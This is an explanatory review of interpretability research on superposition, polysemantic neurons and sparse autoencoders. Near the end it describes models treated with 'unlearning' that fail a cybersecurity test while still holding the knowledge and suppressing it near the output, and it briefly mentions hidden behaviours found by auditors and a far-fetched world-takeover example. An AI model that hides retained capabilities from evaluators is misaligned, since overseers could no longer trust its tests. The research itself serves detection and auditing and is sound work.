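The first experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, no matter how sparse the features were.

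Elhage and colleagues then reduced the problem to two features and one dimension to map when superposition occurs. The network can store only the first feature, only the second, or both, by writing one as a positive number and the other as a negative one. The third option fails when both features are active, because the two numbers cancel.

The boundaries are easy to calculate if each feature is either on or off. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I, and let each be on with probability p. Storing both gives an expected loss of p²(1 + I), because the network misses both whenever they occur together. The expected loss is Ip(1 − p) if the network stores only the first and p(1 − p) if it stores only the second. With equal importance, storing both is best when p is below 1/3. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, storing both is best only when p is below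 1/12. Above that, the risk of losing the important feature outweighs the benefit of keeping the minor one.

The trained networks showed the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase diagram because a small change in sparsity or importance can abruptly move a feature from one outcome to another, much as a small change in temperature can melt ice.

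With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes. To identify them, the researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / sum over j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the three features 120 degrees apart, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three together use two dimensions. The values in the trained networks clustered at 3/4 (a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted). Features in different shapes did not interfere with each other at all. Elhage and colleagues themselves suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model.

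Later work supports that suspicion. The features in most of these experiments were independent, but real features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when their directions overlap, the interference helps the network reconstruct both. The directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in real language models, and related words formed clusters instead of spreading out. The clusters were clearest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

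### Mixed neurons without superposition

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, since a layer with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, so polysemanticity alone doesn't show that a layer has more features than neurons or that the features' directions overlap.

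The features may not line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent "French" as (0.71, 0.71) and "cooking" as (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, but their directions are perpendicular, so rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in two dimensions, because there are only two axes.

Training can also leave a neuron representing more than one feature by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes assigned two features to the same neuron, and a training penalty that favoured sparse activations kept them there.

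A neuron may also respond to a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. If a neuron responded to text about Norway, southern Chile and New Zealand's South Island, it might look polysemantic to anyone who didn't know that all three have fjords.

These causes need different remedies. A suitable rotation would separate perpendicular features, but overlapping features need a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

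### The residual stream and the neurons

Superposition can occur in the residual stream, in the neurons of an MLP, or in both, and evidence about one doesn't show whether it occurs in the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.2 million neurons per layer, and each adds a vector with 7,168 entries to the layer's output. Even if every neuron had a single, distinct meaning, most of those vectors would have to overlap with others. The features would then be in superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons.

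A neuron can also respond to more than one concept when the stream has no superposition. If a stream has two entries and holds "French" in the first and "cooking" in the second, it has no superposition, but a neuron with input weights (1, 1) will fire for either concept. And even if researchers found that most neurons had clear meanings, which is now disputed, the stream could still hold concepts in superposition.

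Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition, because these models can have many neurons without running all of them for every token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

Neurons also have a harder task than the stream, because they must compute new features as well as preserve old ones. In one theoretical construction, they share the work of detecting every pair of active features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are on. The average of the neurons connected to both "French" and "cooking", for example, shows whether that pair is active. Other pairs sometimes trigger the same neurons, but the average stays accurate if few features are active.

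Computing with features takes more neurons than storing them. In theory, the number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width m. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit that the number of feature pairs a network can compute grows at most about as fast as m². The result applies to networks of fixed depth and precision whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of pairs.

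It is less certain whether training finds these solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues later traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes ignoring a feature more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether a network uses each neuron for several features, and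 results for one loss may not carry over to a language model trained with another.

### A possible cause of scaling laws

Superposition may help explain why larger models predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models on features that occurred with different frequencies and adjusted the training algorithm to produce more or less superposition.

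With little superposition, a model of width m stores only about the m most common features. Its loss then depends on how often the other features occur, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. With strong superposition, the model stores all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. A typical overlap is about 1/√m, and the loss depends on its square, so the loss is proportional to 1/m. This 1/m scaling held for many frequency distributions, but not for those where a few features were extremely common.

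Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open-weight language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and its vector in the output matrix as the feature's direction. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the loss fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). They also derived an exponent of 0.88 from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1.

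The match is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the cause. The vectors for 50,000 tokens can't all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions, so some must overlap in the output matrix. The average squared overlap in these models fell roughly as 1/m, but it would for random vectors too. Wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement should come from the additional layers. They did not measure superposition in the middle layers, where most of the interpretability problem lies.

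If Liu and colleagues are right, superposition makes models hard to interpret but also makes them predict well. They recommend designs that encourage superposition, because these might let a smaller model match a larger one. A model that gave every feature its own dimension would have to be much wider to store as many features.

### Features given in advance

The main objection to the toy models is that the researchers chose the features themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, each input is a list of separate, sparse features, and the network's only task is to reproduce that list. The experiments show what a network does if the world consists of such features, but they can't show that a language model represents the world this way. Prieto and colleagues used real text, but they still decided in advance that the features were words.

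This also makes superposition hard to measure in real networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the weight-based measure used for toy models requires knowing which direction belongs to which feature, and nobody has a list of features and their directions for a language model. Without one, researchers can't simply count the features and compare the total with the number of dimensions.

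Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) partly answer the objection in *Sparse Transformer*, using features that a network learned from text. They trained a small five-layer transformer on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only 8 could be active at each position. Most of the neurons they examined had a recognisable meaning, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, to imitate one of the layers.

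The smaller MLP imitated the layer closely, but each of its neurons combined about 150 of the original ones. Each original neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 of the new ones. One new neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including words for parts of the body and expressions of time. The new neurons' weights resembled weighted averages of the original neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control.

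This shows that compressing learned features into fewer neurons can produce the kind of mixing that researchers see in language models. But Korznikov and colleagues imposed the compression, and trained the smaller MLP only to copy the larger one. An ordinary language model has no larger, sparser original to copy, so it may have become polysemantic in another way.

Methods that split activations into many directions also give weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that they can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. It is well demonstrated in toy models and almost unavoidable among the token vectors of the output matrix, but how much of the computation leading up to that matrix depends on it is still unknown.

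## Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

Most neurons in recent language models seem to have one main meaning when they fire strongly, according to several studies from 2026. This contradicts what many researchers had long believed. But the answer depends on how broad a "meaning" can be and whether weak activations count, and specialists disagree about both.

Neurons are an obvious place to look for meaning because rotating them, unlike rotating the residual stream, would change what the network computes. Researchers can study a network directly if its neurons have clear meanings. Otherwise, they need better units, which they usually get by training a second network to split activations into separate features.

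### The case against neurons

The best-known example of a polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in a 2020 article, "Zoom In", as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). They also presented the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in these dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it.

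The results for language models were more mixed. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues tested them with sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron finds the neuron that best predicts a property, such as whether a text is in French. The researchers looked for more than 100 properties in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single property of the context. In the early layers, the models represented many properties with combinations of neurons, apparently in superposition. Even a perfect score would show only that a neuron separates French from the other texts in the sample. The neuron might also respond to something the sample doesn't contain.

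In the same year, OpenAI tried to label every neuron of GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron fired strongly and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that about 1.7% of the neurons, roughly 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A low score could mean that a neuron had no clear meaning or that GPT-4 had missed it.

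Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", also from 2023, studied the one-layer model with the neuron that fired on academic citations and Korean text. A rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14 for how clear a hypothesis their activity suggested. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis. This may have been an unusually hard case, because neurons in a one-layer model can't build on the output of earlier neurons and so may be limited to crude mixtures that a deeper model would refine.

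### Recursive generalization

In his essay, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that he and others had misread this evidence. He started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. He thinks most neurons that appear polysemantic come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins during training to respond to things close to what it already detects, then to things close to those. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata and colleagues had suggested this in 2021, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

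He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also reacts to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times reports that it also reacts to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

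The additional cases matter because people can find some resemblance between almost any two images, and a good description should also predict what else the neuron responds to. But "V shape" isn't the whole description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. It is less obvious how cat legs fit in.

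Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata as saying he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

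Cammarata also rejects the circuit with the dog neurons. He writes that no later neuron uses the combination that he had thought stored the car, and that he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

If a network is short of neurons, superposition should lead it to combine unrelated things in one neuron, because these rarely occur together, while recursive generalization should make its neurons broader. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader neurons in the smaller ones. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large version has separate neurons for specific kinds.

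He also retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added newer architectural features that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained one. Since the size hadn't changed, this is strong evidence that something other than a shortage of neurons made the original neurons hard to interpret.

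InceptionV1 is weaker evidence about language models. It sorts images into 1,000 categories, while a language model has to represent far more than that and so is more likely to pack concepts together. The smaller versions of InceptionV1 partly answer this objection, because they remained readable despite having less capacity for the same task.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, were less complete and harder to understand when based on neurons than when based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that older designs learned messier neurons.

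### Counting meanings in language models

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activations.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately gives a cleaner result than counting whole neurons. If a neuron's activation were positive for boats and negative for tax law, each pole would have one meaning but the neuron would have two. There is still a good reason to count poles separately, because a positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the two have opposite effects.

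The percentages also depend on how strong an activation must be to count, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Counting weak activations therefore gives each neuron more meanings, although he finds that the extra ones are mostly related to the main one. The percentages also depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one meaning or two.

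The tools can make a neuron look messier than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. In the samples he has studied more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of mixtures are not arbitrary for strong activations. Not being arbitrary is an easier standard to meet than having one main job, and the samples were small.

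Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The same network yielded 1.7% in 2023, so the increase can't come from modern models having cleaner neurons. Chance can't explain it either, because the margin of error for a sample of 500 is only about 4 percentage points. Better tools and a different standard must account for the change, but it isn't clear how much is due to each. In 2023 a neuron passed only if a description could predict its activations token by token, and a neuron with one recognisable main meaning could still fail that test. thezvi also warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

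### Weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed up on 10 November with more systematic tests. All five researchers, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that models are readable. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK. Goodfire has put an atlas of neurons online so that outsiders can examine examples.

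The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In one, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts each time the model ran, which raised its loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the true token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts the same proportional rise in loss for a model with about 31% fewer parameters. Tigges and colleagues reasonably call the effect modest.

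The average loss can also hide damage to rare abilities. A rise of 0.058 could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from 1% of tokens whose probability fell from 90% to 0.3% while every other prediction stayed the same. Researchers can probably ignore most weak activations when studying how a model usually predicts text, but they have less reason to when looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

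DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs about 1.3 million neurons for each token, so keeping 7.8% of them would still leave about 100,000.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. This weakens one argument for training a sparse autoencoder, that it reduces a computation to fewer parts. But the neurons in a sparse description may still be hard to understand.

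### Descriptions that predict

To find out how many functions a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it in each context and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions.

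AI agents then experimented on the neurons and described them, and a judge model used the descriptions in several tests. It could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random texts. This is a fairly easy test for a neuron like the Colorado one, because few random passages mention Colorado, so a keyword search might also do well. Telling passages about Colorado from similar passages about Utah would be harder.

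A judge with 95% accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of its flags would be correct.

Tigges and colleagues used a more demanding test of whether a description could stand in for the neuron. The judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token, and they measured how much of the damage from switching the neuron off these estimates repaired. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could repair. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that, the description would undo about 0.006.

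This is better evidence than the 95% figure, because a description has to capture how strongly the neuron fires and at which tokens. But it applies only to high activations. It also doesn't show what would happen if researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, when the remaining errors could add up.

The descriptions also let an AI model write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is hard to do by luck, so the descriptions evidently capture something that drives the strongest activations. But this test provides little evidence about rarer meanings. A text full of references to Colorado could make a neuron fire more strongly than anything in the collection without showing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

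### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of these tests examine what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about password-cracking software and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires did not explain what connects the two prompts.

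The neuron does this by subtracting its output vector, because its gate opens only when the activation is negative. Subtracting the vector favours "John".

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This figure is much lower than the share of neurons that earlier studies found polysemantic, but it measures something different. A neuron could fire on a hundred unrelated topics and would not count toward this figure if it added only one concept each time. The J-lens could also miss a second concept if it has no word for it.

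Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that the same direction may mean different things in different layers, a problem that makes the logit lens unreliable in early layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare neurons from different layers.

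The other objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still make sense of them one at a time.

### What counts as one meaning?

The neuron for "John" shows why specialists can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether a neuron has a single meaning. Judged by its output, it has one. But the two Johns share only a name, so someone who thinks of meanings as ideas rather than words could reasonably say it has two.

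Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he found the essay interesting but thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic, and he called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata thinks the exact threshold matters less than why things share a neuron. He would group two or three related meanings of a neuron together, because the network processes them similarly.

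*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that people can identify in different contexts, such as "financial institution". The definition also allows concepts that humans can't understand, so a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts might represent a single concept peculiar to the machine. This makes it hard to prove that any neuron is polysemantic.

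Recursive generalization has a similar weakness. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable, but with enough steps one could connect almost any two things. The idea needs a test that it could fail. For example, researchers could shuffle the side meanings of many neurons and ask people who don't know the answers to match each one to its neuron. People should do much better than chance if the meanings are related, but not if the combinations are arbitrary.

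Cammarata's records of training can show whether a neuron acquired its meanings through such steps. But a shared history may not help someone reading the network later. If a monitoring tool reports that the "diy" neuron has fired, its user has to find out whether the text contained those letters or was about home repairs. Tigges and colleagues' modes address this problem more directly, by using the rest of the circuit to tell the cases apart.

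Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so Cammarata could be right that superposition is the wrong explanation even if Nanda is right that some of these neurons are polysemantic.

### From labelled neurons to an understood model

Even a correct label for every neuron might not be enough to explain a model. In the first "exclusive or" network, the labels for A and B explain what the network computes only when combined with the formula for its output, A − 2B. A language model has similar connections among millions of neurons.

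Nanda worries about combinations of this kind. He gave Hindustan Times the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, might be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but 100,000 active neurons would form about 5 billion pairs, too many for anyone to check separately.

Small gaps in understanding also add up. If researchers don't understand 3% of neuron poles, and a computation uses 100 poles picked at random, there is about a 95% chance that it includes at least one they don't understand. That pole might be unimportant, but a researcher who wanted a guarantee would have to find out.

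Cammarata expects the gaps to become easier to fill. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed limits where the others can go. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which he finds easier to recognise, so he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part of interest. For example, he suspects a search for "deception" would miss details in the smaller mechanisms that contribute to it. Studying neurons directly might be most of what the field needs, though he describes this idea as highly speculative.

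Other readers disagreed about how much of Cammarata's argument to accept. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon said the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. An observer quoted by thezvi found interpretability researchers much less impressed than OpenAI staff who work outside the field. Hyperdimensional welcomed the essay but warned that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Head Topics reported that Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, pointed out that the findings had not been peer reviewed.

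Using neurons for a practical task avoids some of this dispute. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training.

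Neurons were most informative in a study of "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that developers had treated with such methods. The models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of 1,987 cybersecurity questions fell towards chance. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

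Changes in certain neurons help explain how the models could fail the test without losing the knowledge. With the methods that scored best on the test, some neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning than before, which added noise that disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other methods, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. The study didn't test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

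This is good evidence that neurons are useful units for finding out how training changed a model. The result depends less on whether each neuron has a single meaning, because Shone and Dunlap could compare every neuron with its earlier version. An auditor who has only the finished model can't make that comparison and would have to rely more on the labels.

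## Can learned dictionaries separate the mixed concepts?

Learned dictionaries can separate many of the concepts that overlap in a model's activations. But they leave part of each activation unexplained, and the concepts they find depend on the size of the dictionary and on chance. A dictionary here is a long list of directions, and researchers hope each one has a single meaning. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable as they are, the residual stream has no natural coordinates, so researchers still need a way to choose directions in it.

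### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with one very wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns the model's activation h into hidden activations z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each hidden unit corresponds to one dictionary entry. Column i of W_dec is the direction of entry i, and zᵢ is the amount of it in the reconstruction. Because the hidden layer is wider than h, the network could simply copy h through it and learn nothing. Training therefore adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

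L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Ideally the penalty would be the number of active entries, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The sum of the activations is a workable substitute. The constant λ sets the tradeoff between a smaller error and a sparser description.

Suppose h has two entries and the dictionary has three: "French" (1, 0), "cooking" (0, 1) and "French recipe" (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder's weights for them be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with biases of 0, −1 and 0. For h = (3.4, 3.7), the hidden activations are

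- French: 3.4 − 3.7 = −0.3, which the ReLU sets to 0
- cooking: −3.4 + 3.7 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU sets to 0
- French recipe: 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The activation differs from this by (0.4, −0.3), which gives a squared error of 0.25. Using 3.4 of "French" and 3.7 of "cooking" would have no error but a larger penalty. The pair has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (0.71 versus 0.75), but the single entry does when λ = 0.2 (1.25 versus 1.42). The choice between one concept and two depends on a constant the researcher sets, and the loss doesn't depend on how the model uses the activation.

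The penalty also makes entries look weaker than they are. For h = (3, 4) and λ = 1, reporting "French recipe" as 4.5 gives a lower loss than the correct value of 5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest hidden activations and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active entries directly.

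Researchers can also use a dictionary to steer a model. To double "French recipe" in the example, they add another (3, 4) to the original activation, which gives (6.4, 7.7). If they instead fed the model the decoder's output, (6, 8), they would also remove the unexplained part and could not tell which change had caused the effect.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not what the next MLP does with it. A transcoder has a similar design, but it receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output:

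L = |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

Suppose an MLP turns (3, 0), which represents "Michael Jordan", into (0, 6), which represents "basketball". An autoencoder could describe the input as 3 × (1, 0). A transcoder entry could read the direction (1, 0) and write (0, 2), so its output would be 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6), linking the athlete to the sport. Because the vector it writes is fixed, the strength of its direct connection to a later entry is the dot product of that vector with the direction the later entry reads, ignoring normalisation. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues proposed transcoders in 2024 as a way to find circuits.

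Both methods have to encode their input as a set of features, so they often find the same ones, as Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. The methods differ most when an MLP uses only part of its input. If an MLP dealt mainly with word endings, its transcoder would concentrate on features for word endings, while an autoencoder would still have to reproduce its whole input. A transcoder can also match an MLP's outputs but compute them differently, as with the two "exclusive or" networks.

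### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. The median feature scored 12 on the 14-point scale, which rates how clear a hypothesis a unit's activity suggests.

One feature fired on Arabic script, and no single neuron did the same. The feature's direction had substantial weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text in Arabic script.

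When they replaced the neurons' activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provided. If the MLP lowered the loss by 0.5, for example, the replacement would raise it by about 0.1. A dictionary of 131,072 features with a weaker penalty kept 94.5%. In the same year, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that dictionary features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than directions found by other methods.

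*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Many features, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries had been trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery and flaws in computer code. The researchers warned against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without itself telling lies.

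On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead. When they replaced the residual stream at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Under the compute scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 12%. For example, a loss of 2 would rise to 2.24, and the typical probability of the true token would fall from 13.5% to 10.6%.

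The same dictionary scores 98.2% on the measure that Bricken and colleagues used, which compares the loss added by the dictionary's reconstruction with the loss added by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing it raised the loss from 2 to 12, a dictionary that scored 98.2% would still add 0.18. The comparison with training compute gives a better idea of how much the reconstruction misses.

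Feature descriptions can also look better than they are. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on the word *stop*" scored well on an automated test, because the test mostly rewarded descriptions for covering the cases where the feature fires and hardly penalised them for including cases where it doesn't.

### What the dictionaries leave out

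A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error, but the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their results implies that, with 32 active features, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionary sizes they tested. They suggest that part of the activation may be noise or have some structure other than a sum of a few directions.

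Learned dictionaries also miss rare concepts. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features that had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also has information about small coffee shops there, and each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. He infers that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary and calls the missing ones a kind of dark matter, though he offers this as an informal thought.

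More training text would help only slowly. A concept that comes up once in 10 billion tokens would appear about four times in the text used for the GPT-4 dictionary, which is very few examples to learn a direction from.

### Features that change with the dictionary

A feature can split into several when the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for Base64 text in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the text it fired on and found readable characters. So splitting can reveal real distinctions that a smaller dictionary misses. But it has no obvious stopping point, and one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

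Absorption is a more serious problem, because it makes a feature's name misleading. Suppose the directions for "woman's name" and "Lily" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the name Lily produces the activation (1, 1). Using both entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) can reproduce the activation exactly with a penalty of only 1.41λ, so training favours a "Lily" feature that also carries the information about women's names. The general feature then fires on Mary and Susan but not on Lily, and someone using it to find women's names couldn't tell from the examples where it fires that it misses some.

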